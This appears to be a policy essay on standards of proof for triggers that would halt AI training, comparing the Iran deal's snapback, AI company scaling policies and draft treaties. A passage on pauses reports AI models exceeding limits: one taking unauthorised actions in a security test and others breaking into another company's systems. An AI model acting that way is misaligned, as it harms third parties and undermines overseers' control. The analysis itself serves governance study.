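The Iran nuclear deal of July 2015 avoided arguments over proof in another way. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and the Security Council lifted its sanctions on Iran. The other parties were the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. The Western governments wanted to be able to restore the sanctions if Iran cheated, without a Russian or Chinese veto.

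Under Resolution 2231, which put the 2015 Iran nuclear deal into effect, any participant could notify the UN Security Council of an issue that it "believes constitutes significant non-performance". The Council then had 30 days to adopt a resolution keeping the sanctions lifted. If it adopted none, the old sanctions returned automatically, and any permanent member could ensure this by vetoing the resolution. Diplomats called this "snapback". Ministers and an advisory panel could discuss a complaint first, but they could not block it. Neither the deal nor the resolution defined "significant", and no outside body had to confirm the alleged non-performance.

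The first attempt to use snapback failed. President Trump had withdrawn from the deal in 2018, but in August 2020 his administration notified the Council that Iran was not meeting its commitments. Thirteen of the other fourteen members objected that the United States was no longer a participant. The administration announced a month later that the sanctions were back, and almost everyone ignored the announcement.

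On 28 August 2025, Britain, France and Germany, which had never left the deal, tried to restore the sanctions on Iran. Iran had enriched uranium to 60 percent purity, far above the deal's limit of 3.67 percent, although it argued that the American withdrawal had entitled it to stop complying. On 19 September a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted failed, with 4 votes in favor, 9 against and 2 abstentions. A Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay failed a week later by the same margin, and the sanctions returned on 27 September.

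Russia and China called the procedure invalid, arguing that the Europeans had not properly completed the earlier steps and had broken the deal themselves. In October they joined Iran in declaring that Resolution 2231 had expired. In June 2026 the IAEA Board passed a resolution that treats the restored demands, including a halt to enrichment, as binding on Iran. The resolution's text, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), gives the vote as 21 to 3, with 10 abstentions.

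The missing standard of proof caused no trouble in either attempt to invoke snapback, because everyone knew roughly how much uranium Iran had enriched. The arguments were about who could complain and whether they had followed the procedure. A snapback based on a disputed intelligence report would have been a harder test of the wording.

Restoring sanctions also differs from stopping AI training in who can carry it out. European governments could enforce sanctions themselves by freezing Iranian assets, even while Russia and China refused to take part, but they could not have shut down a data centre in Shanghai or Texas that way. Letting one government's belief trigger a response is most useful when that government can also carry out the response.

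### Speed, acceptance and who gained

| Body or text | Who judged the evidence | Speed | Acceptance | Who gained from the silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Court of Justice | Judges | Two to fourteen years | Losing states often resisted | Judges, who kept their discretion, and often the accused state |
| IAEA Board | A majority of 35 governments | 22 months from report to finding in 2003–2005; about six years from 2019 | Wide in 2006; Russia and China opposed in 2025–2026 | Iran, and governments that wanted time to negotiate |
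| Resolution 1441 | Each government for itself | War after four months, with no agreed finding | The Council split | First every signatory, then the governments ready to act alone |
| Iran deal snapback | The complaining government | 30 days | Russia, China and Iran rejected it | The complaining governments |

These cases differ in too many ways for the table to isolate the effect of an unstated standard. Courts, for example, are slow for many reasons, including long hearings and disputes over jurisdiction. The four texts also came about differently. The Court's Statute largely copies its predecessor's 1920 statute, and there is little sign that its drafters bargained over a standard of proof. The Iran deal set the standard at one government's belief because Western negotiators wanted a trigger that others could not block. Of the four, only Resolution 1441 is a clear case of governments leaving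 questions of proof open so that they could all agree.

How quickly governments acted seems to have depended mostly on what happened while they were still arguing. Iran kept operating its centrifuges during most of the IAEA's deliberations, so governments that wanted more evidence could delay action by not voting. The snapback procedure reversed this, because sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted within a month to stop them. Governments that doubted the complaint then needed nine votes and no veto.

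Even a court that gives detailed reasons cannot count on states accepting its rulings. Myanmar called the International Court of Justice's genocide ruling unfair the day after the judgment, according to AFP's *Myanmar says international court's genocide ruling unfair* (2026). But the Court had stated its standard of proof before Myanmar's case began, so Myanmar could not claim that the judges had invented one for its case. A government that lost the first case before a new AI panel with no stated standard could make that claim.

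## What happened when AI companies set triggers without fixing the proof required?

Since 2023, several AI companies have set triggers for themselves and then had to decide whether a real model had met them, although no government has yet had to stop training a model because a treaty's trigger was met. The companies' policies usually describe what a dangerous model could do, but not how sure the company must be that it has built one.

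### The promise made in Seoul

Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and China's Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Four more joined later. Each company promised to publish thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below them. The commitments contain no standard of proof. Each company sets its own thresholds, tests its own models and judges the results, so a company that dislikes a result can move the threshold without clearly breaking its promise.

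By the end of 2025, about a dozen of the twenty had published a framework with thresholds. Anthropic (2026) notes in a post about its own policy that California, New York and the European Union now require developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. But the promise to stop has proved harder to keep. In February 2026 Anthropic, the first company to publish such a policy, announced that it could not commit to stopping alone.

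### Tests fixed in advance

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, eight months before the Seoul summit. The policy committed the company to stricter safeguards against misuse and theft whenever a model reached a stated level of capability, such as being able to help people make biological weapons. It called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, with ASL-2 for the models of the day and ASL-3 for more dangerous ones. This implied a duty to pause, because the company could not keep training more powerful models until it had finished the safeguards they needed.

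Anthropic deliberately left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined because it could not tell what safeguards models at those levels would need. It hoped that by the time those models arrived, the world would see the dangers clearly and governments would help. States took a similar risk with the 1985 ozone convention, which left the details for later.

The first version fixed part of the proof required. Staff had to test models every three months and leave a safety margin, so that a test would give warning while a model was still well short of the threshold. After a year, Anthropic (2026) listed its lapses on its policy page. One round of tests had finished three days late. The tests in one area were not designed to establish the margin. Staff had also replaced some specified tasks with better ones, although the policy could be read as requiring an amendment first. The lapses were minor,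 and Anthropic could identify them because the rules were specific.

The company concluded that it needed more flexibility. From October 2024 its staff no longer had to rely on tests specified in advance, but they had to argue that a model was sufficiently far from the threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains in its changelog that fixed tests could miss new risks or be stricter than the danger required, and that the best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. These are good reasons, and they would apply to a treaty too, but the change replaced a test result with a judgement about whether an argument was good enough.

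### "Unable to rule out"

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which applied in the spring of 2025, put the burden of proof on the company. Staff had to show that a new model was unlikely to reach a threshold. They needed "strong evidence" from tests that the model lacked the relevant skills, and a "compelling case" that they had considered the main ways someone could misuse it. The chief executive and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether staff had shown this. If not, the company would treat the model as though it had crossed the threshold. If a model in training matched one that required ASL-3 security, the policy explicitly required the company to pause training until that security was in place.

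Claude Opus 4, released on 22 May 2025, was the first model to set off this trigger. In one trial, people who used it to plan how to acquire a biological weapon scored about two and a half times as high as people who had only the internet. Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards without determining that the model had crossed the threshold, because it could no longer rule that out.

"Unable to rule out" combines a standard of proof with a burden of proof. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that ruling something out means being 95 percent sure it is false. A 5 percent chance of danger is then enough to set off the trigger, far below the 60 percent in the earlier example of the Inspection Panel. A footnote to the policy refers to ruling out the risk "to our satisfaction", so the real figure, if there was one, depended on what satisfied two officials.

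Anthropic could accept such a low standard of proof because the response was not very burdensome. The ASL-3 safeguards were mainly filters that detect and block dangerous requests and answers, plus tighter security, and Anthropic later reported that it had put them in place at reasonable cost. Under the formula in the first section, if missing a dangerous model is 20 times as bad as adding safeguards needlessly, the company should act at a probability of about 5 percent. If a needless pause were ten times as bad as needless safeguards, it would be half as bad as missing the danger, and the company should wait until the probability reached 33 percent. People who are happy to take precautions on weak evidence may therefore want much stronger evidence before they shut anything down.

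Anthropic also controlled what the trigger required. On 14 May, eight days before it activated ASL-3, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against theft by sophisticated insiders, meaning employees with access to the systems that handle the model. It reasoned that the dangers in question did not depend much on such theft. That may be right, but a party to a treaty could not have made that change on its own a week before the duty applied.

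A low bar causes problems once every new model clears it. The policy also had a threshold for a model that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not meet this threshold, but wrote that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would have liked. It still published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work, which was close to what crossing the threshold would have required. METR (2026), a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, later reviewed the case Anthropic made that month about automated research and found that the case did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, METR objected to the size and framing of a staff survey Anthropic used as evidence.

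### The zone of ambiguity

Two weeks after the Opus 4.6 decision, Anthropic rewrote the policy and removed its duty to pause unilaterally. Its post about the change describes a "zone of ambiguity" in which some models had clearly come close to a threshold, but the company could not tell whether they had passed it.

In biology, for example, Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests did not show that the risk was high either, because knowing the answers is different from being able to make a weapon in a laboratory. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish.

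Anthropic had hoped the thresholds would help persuade other companies and governments to act, but it now reported that "our internal uncertainty translates into a weak external case" for joint action. A developer can add safeguards when it is unsure, but it is harder to persuade a rival or a legislature that they must act on that uncertainty. This explanation is plausible, although the post gives no example of a government that refused to act because the evidence was uncertain.

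The post gives two other reasons for the rewrite. One is that governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and safety had gained little traction in Washington. The other is that no company could meet the highest requirements alone. The post cites a RAND report which found that security good enough to stop the most capable governments from stealing a model was not currently possible, and would probably need help from national security agencies.

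The new policy's introduction attributes the change mainly to a "collective action problem". If one developer paused while others carried on with weaker safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Critics put the same explanation less kindly, saying that Anthropic had abandoned the promise because keeping it would have meant falling behind. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the company's later share prospectus showed that Anthropic would not slow down unless the whole industry did, and that its business plan depended on using AI to build better AI.

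Competition probably mattered more than ambiguity. Even with a written standard of proof and certainty that a model was dangerous, Anthropic would still have had to decide whether to stop while its rivals continued. The new policy also does little to reduce the ambiguity, since it replaces lists of safeguards with a requirement that developers make a "strong argument" for safety. Anthropic concedes that one party's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's.

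The company still promises to delay development in some cases. It will do so if it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have a comparably powerful model and it cannot make a strong argument that the risk is contained. It will also delay to catch up on safety if it has "strong evidence" that all its leading competitors have strong safeguards. The company acknowledges in the policy that it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition holds. Uncertainty about competitors therefore leaves it free to continue, whereas under the 2025 rules uncertainty about a model brought in safeguards and could stop training.

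### Pausing without a trigger

Anthropic nevertheless paused some of its training that summer, having clarified in April that it remained free to do so whenever it saw fit. At the start of September it disclosed that it had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). The pause followed two incidents, in one of which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test by Britain's AI Security Institute. OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks in August after several of its models broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during an internal test.

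Neither company had to argue about probabilities, because the models had already done something alarming. That was the easiest kind of evidence to act on, but it came only after the event. The companies also decided for themselves when to end the pauses. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called the pauses a good first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions.

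OpenAI later adopted a more exact rule for a smaller problem. Its new monitoring tools alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity by a model, and trigger an automatic pause if staff cannot resolve the alert in that time. Nobody has to prove that the model is misbehaving. Such a rule is practical when a mistake only interrupts a task, but it would be much harder to accept for an entire training programme.

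### A factor of 1.97

The next argument was over a numerical threshold. The February policy singled out AI that could compress two years of progress into one. By July, according to the newsletter article *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the wording covered a doubling in the pace of progress that Anthropic would "observe or expect". The company had to compare its pace with what it would expect without significant help from AI. It also had to be plausible that AI, and not just more staff or computing power, accounted for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend had to seem likely to speed up further if it continued.

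In August, Anthropic's public risk report described a large speed-up from AI that fell short of doubling the pace. The private version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that its central estimate was a factor of just under two, which Anthropic thought more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also thought the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR, which had access to the private version, calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

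METR thought the public report had understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that the models of 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but considered it plausible that they had crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

Whether the threshold had been crossed depended on a standard of proof that nobody had written down. The estimate was 1.97 and more likely too high than too low, so the threshold of two was not met on the balance of probabilities or by clear and convincing evidence. But a company would have had to declare it crossed if its rule was to assume so unless it could rule this out. Anthropic took this approach to biological weapons in 2025. Replacing "dramatic acceleration", the phrase in the 2025 policy, with a factor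 of two made the condition much clearer but did not settle which standard of proof applied.

METR also published a broader study on 5 November, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026). *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR's researchers had spent about 11 weeks analysing internal data and interviewing staff (Chan and Huamani, 2026). They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, mostly with the help of AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace (Mowshowitz, 2026), which leaves open whether the pace had doubled.

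Readers could not check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. METR added that many of the redacted items had several plausible interpretations, so full publication might not have ended the argument.

Five days later, Anthropic declared the threshold met in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a document for investors ahead of its public share sale. As Zinner quotes it, the company based the decision on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. The day before the declaration, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one was about a single model, while the declaration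 was about a trend.

There is a good argument for acting on expectations, because benchmarks measure models that already exist, and by the time they show faster progress the research behind it is over. The company had admitted in an earlier amendment, on 2 November, that it noticed a significant acceleration only afterwards. But a forecast is harder to check than a test result, and METR could not publish the forecasts for future models. The filing also does not specify which future models the company had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when.

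Under the policy, the declaration led to a set of company plans, including detailed logs of AI development, ambitious security research and outside review of risk reports. It did not require a halt. The stricter measures were recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic had already said it could not promise to follow alone. This fits the pattern of 2025, when the company was also willing to act on weak evidence because the response was manageable. But there may be other explanations, since METR's reports had just put the question in the news and a company selling shares can face lawsuits if it plays down a risk. The episode therefore can't show whether Anthropic would have made the same finding if that finding had required it to stop training.

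### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have thresholds for the same danger but ask for different kinds of evidence. The comparison below uses OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025.

| Company | Trigger for AI that speeds up AI research | What counts as meeting it | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2026) | AI helps to double the pace of progress | The company observes the doubling or expects it | Security, logging and outside review |
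| OpenAI | AI can fully automate AI research | A superhuman research agent, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Halt development until the company has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | AI progress substantially faster than in the past, or full automation of any Google team working on AI | For the first, the model has already been used to achieve it; for the second, the model can do it | Stronger security, and a written safety case before release or large-scale internal use |

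OpenAI's wording comes closest to a halt commitment, but it also allows the company to wait a long time for proof. A model that speeds up research fivefold could produce a lot of progress during the "several months" in which the company checks that the speed lasts. OpenAI could act earlier under the other trigger, a superhuman research agent, but only if its leaders agreed that they had one. The framework also lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI announces the change publicly and meets some other conditions.

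Google DeepMind deals with uncertainty by setting an alert below the threshold. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro set off the alert for models that could help with cyberattacks. The company had found that a version in the following months might cross the threshold, but not that this one already had. An alert like this gives people time to prepare, and it needs less proof because it commits the company to less.

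None of the three frameworks gives a percentage or a legal standard of proof for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI has responded to unclear evidence much as Anthropic did. In July 2025 it applied its stricter biological safeguards to ChatGPT Agent, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

### From companies to governments

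A company judges its own models, so it can set a low standard of proof without persuading anyone else. Its officials weigh the test results, decide when to stop and bear the consequences. A government that judged its own models under a halt treaty would be in much the same position, and could also take easy precautions early while putting off a halt. But caution would not be enough for one government to stop the other's training. Washington, for example, is unlikely to close data centres in Texas just because Beijing cannot rule out that an American model is dangerous.

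A company can also rewrite its rule. Anthropic (2026) lists nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in the last six months of that period. A state normally needs the other parties' consent to amend a treaty, which would prevent it from narrowing a duty eight days before the duty applied. The state could still adopt a new interpretation of a term the treaty leaves out, or withdraw.

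Competition might be less of a problem for a treaty than it was for Anthropic. A company that stops alone gives its rivals a lead, which is why Anthropic called in June 2026 for a joint pause that outsiders could verify. If the United States and China both stopped, and each could see that the other had, neither would fall far behind. But it could still be unclear whether a model had crossed the line, and each government would know less about the other's models than Anthropic knew about its own. METR had to leave out evidence that might help other developers, even though the company had invited it in. American officials similarly withheld their tracking data on the Russian 9M729 missile, and a government with a lead in AI would have at least as much reason to keep its training records from a rival's inspectors.

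Anthropic ended its promise to pause unilaterally, and in the same policy it recommends that countries harmonise their AI rules, "including standards of evidence", to avoid a race to the bottom.

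## Would the leading AI states sign sooner if the standard of proof were left out?

No government has negotiated a clause that would halt AI training, with or without a standard of proof, so there is no direct evidence on whether leaving the standard out would persuade states to sign. The indirect evidence comes from petitions, draft treaties, and the loosely worded promises about AI that the United States and China have made to each other since 2024.

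### What petitions gained by staying vague

In September 2025, during the UN General Assembly, more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "red lines", meaning bans on the most dangerous uses and behaviours of AI, with robust enforcement. The call does not list the bans, but its organisers give examples in a separate Q&A, including AI that controls nuclear weapons, AI that helps to build weapons of mass destruction, and AI that can copy or significantly improve itself without human permission. As of December 2026, governments have not reached such an agreement.

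In an online discussion, a critic complained that almost none of the example red lines had a recognisable point at which someone crosses it. Models get gradually better at tests of self-replication, for instance, and some arguably help with weapons of mass destruction already. The critic made up deliberately bad red lines, such as a ban on AI that threatens the jobs of a substantial share of the population, and saw no difference in form between these and the real ones. The critic also predicted conflict later, because people had signed believing they supported very different things.

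Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who runs the French Center for AI Safety and helped to organise the call, defended its breadth. He said the call was a first step and that choosing the best lines would come next. He wanted a technical body to work out the details and update them as the science changed, so the treaty would not need to include them. He conceded that the wording could look evasive and that negotiating the lines might be painful, but he thought the press coverage had been worth it.

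Segerie insisted on having a threshold. He pointed out that nuclear and aviation regulators accept some fixed chance of catastrophe, such as one in 10,000 a year, and he didn't much care if the figure was ten times higher or lower. That attitude suits an industry whose regulator can pick a number and impose it on every operator. Washington and Beijing have no regulator above them, and each would expect to gain or lose by the choice of number. One of the stricter lines he suggested would ban the release of systems with a "non-trivial" probability of killing everyone, as judged by an international panel of experts. That wording leaves the number open to dispute, because some experts would call a 1 percent chance trivial while others would be horrified by it.

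"Pacing the Frontier", published by AI company employees in July 2026, asked for even less. Its 1,224 signers made a single request, that the US government "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet or describe the evidence that would justify doing so. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, called the language "notably careful and slightly vague". Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told her that the signers he had talked to did not want a pause but wanted to be able to have one later.

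The letter's vagueness seems to have helped it attract signatures. Anthropic's chief executive signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. According to Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the wording let people sign even if they thought there was not yet enough evidence to act. The signers' comments support this. One OpenAI researcher wrote that humanity must coordinate a slowdown to survive. Another OpenAI employee was against stopping, and a third thought the world might soon want an indefinite ban. They would presumably have disagreed about any standard of proof the organisers had included.

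Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, disliked the result, particularly the phrase "address emerging risks", which a reader could take to mean today's security failures when a signer meant human extinction. Mowshowitz agreed that the phrase was deliberately ambiguous. He also would have preferred blunter language, but thought the word "stop" would have lost many signatures.

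This is about the closest thing to evidence that leaving out the standard of proof attracts support, and it is weak. Nobody circulated a stricter version for comparison, and the judgement about lost signatures comes from a supporter of the letter. An earlier petition suggests the opposite. In October 2025, tens of thousands of people called for a ban on superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability, until the public strongly supported building it and there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could do so safely and keep control. That is a demanding standard of proof, and it puts the burden on whoever wants to build the system, yet people still signed. But few of them would have had to stop anything themselves, and a petition binds nobody, so we can't infer much from either case about a government that would have to close its own data centres.

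### Exact numbers and one vague word

Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* lists what a credible pause must specify, and says that well-resourced developers in several countries would have to agree to stop "under the same conditions". If the United States halted at a 30 percent probability of danger and China kept training until 75 percent, they would be stopping under different conditions, even if they had signed the same text. The essay therefore seems to require a shared standard of proof, though it doesn't mention one. Anthropic was more concerned with verification. It expects that it would slow down or pause if the other leading developers verifiably did so too, and it warns that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos.

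The most detailed draft treaty is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley, California. The If Anyone Builds It website has a less detailed version. The United States and China would form an Executive Council, which could later admit other states. An agency under the council, the Coalition Technical Body, would monitor training.

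The drafters set numerical limits wherever they could. The draft caps new training runs at 10²⁴ operations and further training of existing models at 10²³. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval. Owners must keep any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) in a facility that inspectors can visit. Scher and colleagues explain that numerical caps prevent disputes over "differing interpretations of qualitative language".

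The drafters would have preferred to limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. They limited training computation instead, because inspectors can measure it, and set the limit low, slightly below the amount used for some of the leading models of August 2025. Scientific uncertainty led them to write a more precise rule, so it does not always justify a vague one.

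The draft is much looser about everything that requires judgement.

| Action | Wording on the evidence | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations | None | American and Chinese inspectors, either of whom can refuse |
| Pausing a run under way | Monitoring "indicates worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors" | The Technical Body, subject to an American or Chinese veto |
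| Inspecting a suspected site | "Credible information" | The United States and China by consensus |
| Sabotage or military strikes to prevent superintelligence | "Credible evidence" | Any member, with a review by the Council |

Either government can block a training run before it begins by withholding approval, without having to prove anything. Once the run has begun, the Technical Body can order a pause, but any member of the Council can veto the Body's decisions, and the text makes no exception for pauses. Washington could apparently veto an order to pause an American run. It could also refuse consensus for an inspection of an American site.

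The draft contains one strong rule about proof. If anyone conducts unauthorised development beyond the training limits, the parties "shall" assume that the aim was to create superintelligence. Accusers would have to prove the size of the run, which is at least measurable, but not the developer's intent. The rule does not cover a run that stays within the limits and produces a worrying model.

Scher and colleagues defend the numbers at length in their commentary on the training article but don't explain "worrisome". They may have expected negotiators to define the word, since they call their figures guesses and leave many details to annexes. They were deliberately explicit about military action. They note that similar agreements often leave the threat of force implicit, but they think stating it would strengthen deterrence and reduce misuse. They still left each member to decide for itself,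 at least initially, how much evidence counts as credible.

The vetoes probably affect whether governments sign more than the word "worrisome" does. A government can accept the word without much anxiety if it can overrule whoever applies it. If the drafters removed the vetoes, I would expect both governments' lawyers to ask for a definition.

### What Washington and Beijing have accepted

American and Chinese leaders have reached several short understandings about AI since 2024, none of them a treaty. In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, would decide on any use of nuclear weapons. It was the two countries' first agreement on this, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*, and it followed months in which China had reportedly resisted nuclear arms talks.

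The leaders did not define human control. Suppose an officer has three minutes to approve a strike that software has recommended, using a picture of the battlefield that other software has assembled. In a sense a human has decided, but the understanding doesn't specify whether that is enough. The leaders also set up no way to check compliance. The public accounts don't explain either omission. One possible reason is that the promise required little of Washington, because the Biden administration had adopted a similar rule for its own forces the month before. In May 2026 the South China Morning Post still described more detailed talks on the subject as only a possibility.

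That month President Trump visited Beijing, and the two governments published differing accounts. The White House reported agreement that Iran cannot have a nuclear weapon and a shared goal of removing nuclear weapons from North Korea. Chinese statements affirmed neither, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*. Both sides used a Chinese phrase, "constructive relationship of strategic stability". In arms control, strategic stability usually means that neither side has a reason to strike first, but the Arms Control Association thinks China's phrase is as much about politics and economics as about the military balance. Neither account explicitly mentioned technology competition, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed*.

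One difference was that China had not confirmed an American figure of more than $17 billion a year in farm purchases. In Michigan Public's *The aftermath of Trump-Xi summit* (2026), Gabriel Wildau of the advisory firm Teneo suggests that Beijing wanted to seem willing to buy what it needed without seeming bound to a fixed amount. He considers the inconsistencies minor. They may well be minor for soybeans, since buyers and sellers will soon find out how many ships arrive. But if the two governments published different accounts of how much evidence would stop AI training, they might not discover the consequences for years.

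In September, Chinese and American officials discussed AI during trade consultations, which China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes as candid and constructive. When Xi visited Washington a few days later, the governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI, with the next round in November, and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. The two sides use different names for the dialogue. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) uses "artificial intelligence", while the American side calls it the "Super Intelligence" dialogue, according to ChinaTechNews' *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026). This difference is probably harmless, because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. It would be a problem in a treaty, because many researchers reserve the word for systems that nobody has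 built yet.

The incident channel is the nearest thing the two countries have to an AI trigger. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said each side should be able to send prompt warnings of serious incidents involving its models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (2026) notes that public statements don't specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The statements also don't define a serious incident or how sure a government must be that its model was responsible before it sends a warning. The Chinese statement ran to one page and was "light on details", according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). Officials did not explain its gaps, and may not have worked out the details. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

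A vague threshold does little harm in a warning system, because a false alarm leads only to an embarrassing conversation. Similarly, AI companies added safeguards on weak evidence but avoided promising to stop training on it.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent announced on television that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026) quotes him as saying first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, then that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. A drone that picks its own target during a battle might break the broader version and comply with the narrower one. Bessent defined neither "involved" nor "major", and the account comes only from him. More than a week later,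 neither side had explained how the agreement would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

These episodes show that both governments will readily accept undefined terms about AI. They are weaker evidence that vagueness made the agreements possible. Stronger evidence would be a record of one delegation proposing a definition and another refusing it, but the public accounts contain none. The understandings are also shallow agreements, in the sense that Downs and his colleagues used, because neither country is known to have given up a weapon, a model or a data centre as a result. States may accept vague wording easily in a shallow agreement but scrutinise it much more closely in one that could deprive them of their most valuable industry.

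### Why silence might win signatures

A written standard of proof would show how much risk a government is willing to accept. By the formula in the first section, a state that proposes to halt at 10 percent tells its rival that it fears a missed danger nine times as much as a needless halt. The rival could exploit this by raising doubtful alarms, because weak evidence would be enough to trigger a halt. The figure would also be awkward at home, because a president who had signed for 50 percent would have to explain why a 40 percent chance of catastrophe was no reason to stop.

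A low figure might also seem to require an immediate halt. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of a 10 to 25 percent chance that something goes catastrophically wrong for civilisation. They also cite a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of AI researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. These estimates are about AI in general, whereas a trigger would concern a particular model, but campaigners would still quote them as soon as a 10 percent threshold was published. Leaving the figure out of the text makes it harder to argue that the parties are already in breach.

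Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi has said the technology must develop under human control, according to ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). A clause that stopped training on reasonable grounds alone would be hard to reconcile with Trump's remarks. He could sign a clause with no standard of proof and say he expected it never to apply, and Xi could present the same clause as evidence of caution.

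Supporters of leaving out the standard of proof can also argue that AI tests go out of date so quickly that a treaty naming particular tests might be obsolete before any state ratified it. Anthropic reports that models went from low single digits to near-perfect scores in two years on one widely used test of software engineering, and from about 20 percent to the practical maximum in fifteen months on a test of reproducing published research. METR found that one Anthropic model could work on tasks that take people at least 16 hours, which was close to the limit of what METR could measure.

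This is a good reason to leave open which evidence counts, but a weaker reason to omit the standard of proof. Criminal courts kept "beyond reasonable doubt" after fingerprint and DNA evidence were introduced, because the phrase describes how convinced the court must be, whatever the evidence. "Clear and convincing evidence" would likewise still apply after new tests were developed.

Governments can't foresee how often a given standard would be met. If the tests remain crude, "clear and convincing" might never stop a training run, while "reasonable grounds" might stop every one. A government that can't tell which outcome it is agreeing to has a reason to wait. It could also agree to an interim standard and a date for reviewing it, as Abbott and Snidal suggested for uncertain subjects generally, but it would still have to negotiate that standard.

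Leaving out the standard of proof can also reduce how much sovereignty a government gives up by signing a halt treaty, provided it keeps some control over the finding that triggers a halt. Washington and Beijing would have such control through their vetoes in the draft superintelligence treaty.

### Why it might not

Each country has reasons to suspect the other's motives. Asia Times reported that Chinese state media and commentators claimed Washington had called for the September talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand in AI. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai, *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), noted that Anthropic had reportedly filed for a share sale, at a valuation near $1 trillion, days before it published its essay. In the interview about Shenzhen, Bessent said American companies had to keep their lead because it was the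 best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. That same week, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips.

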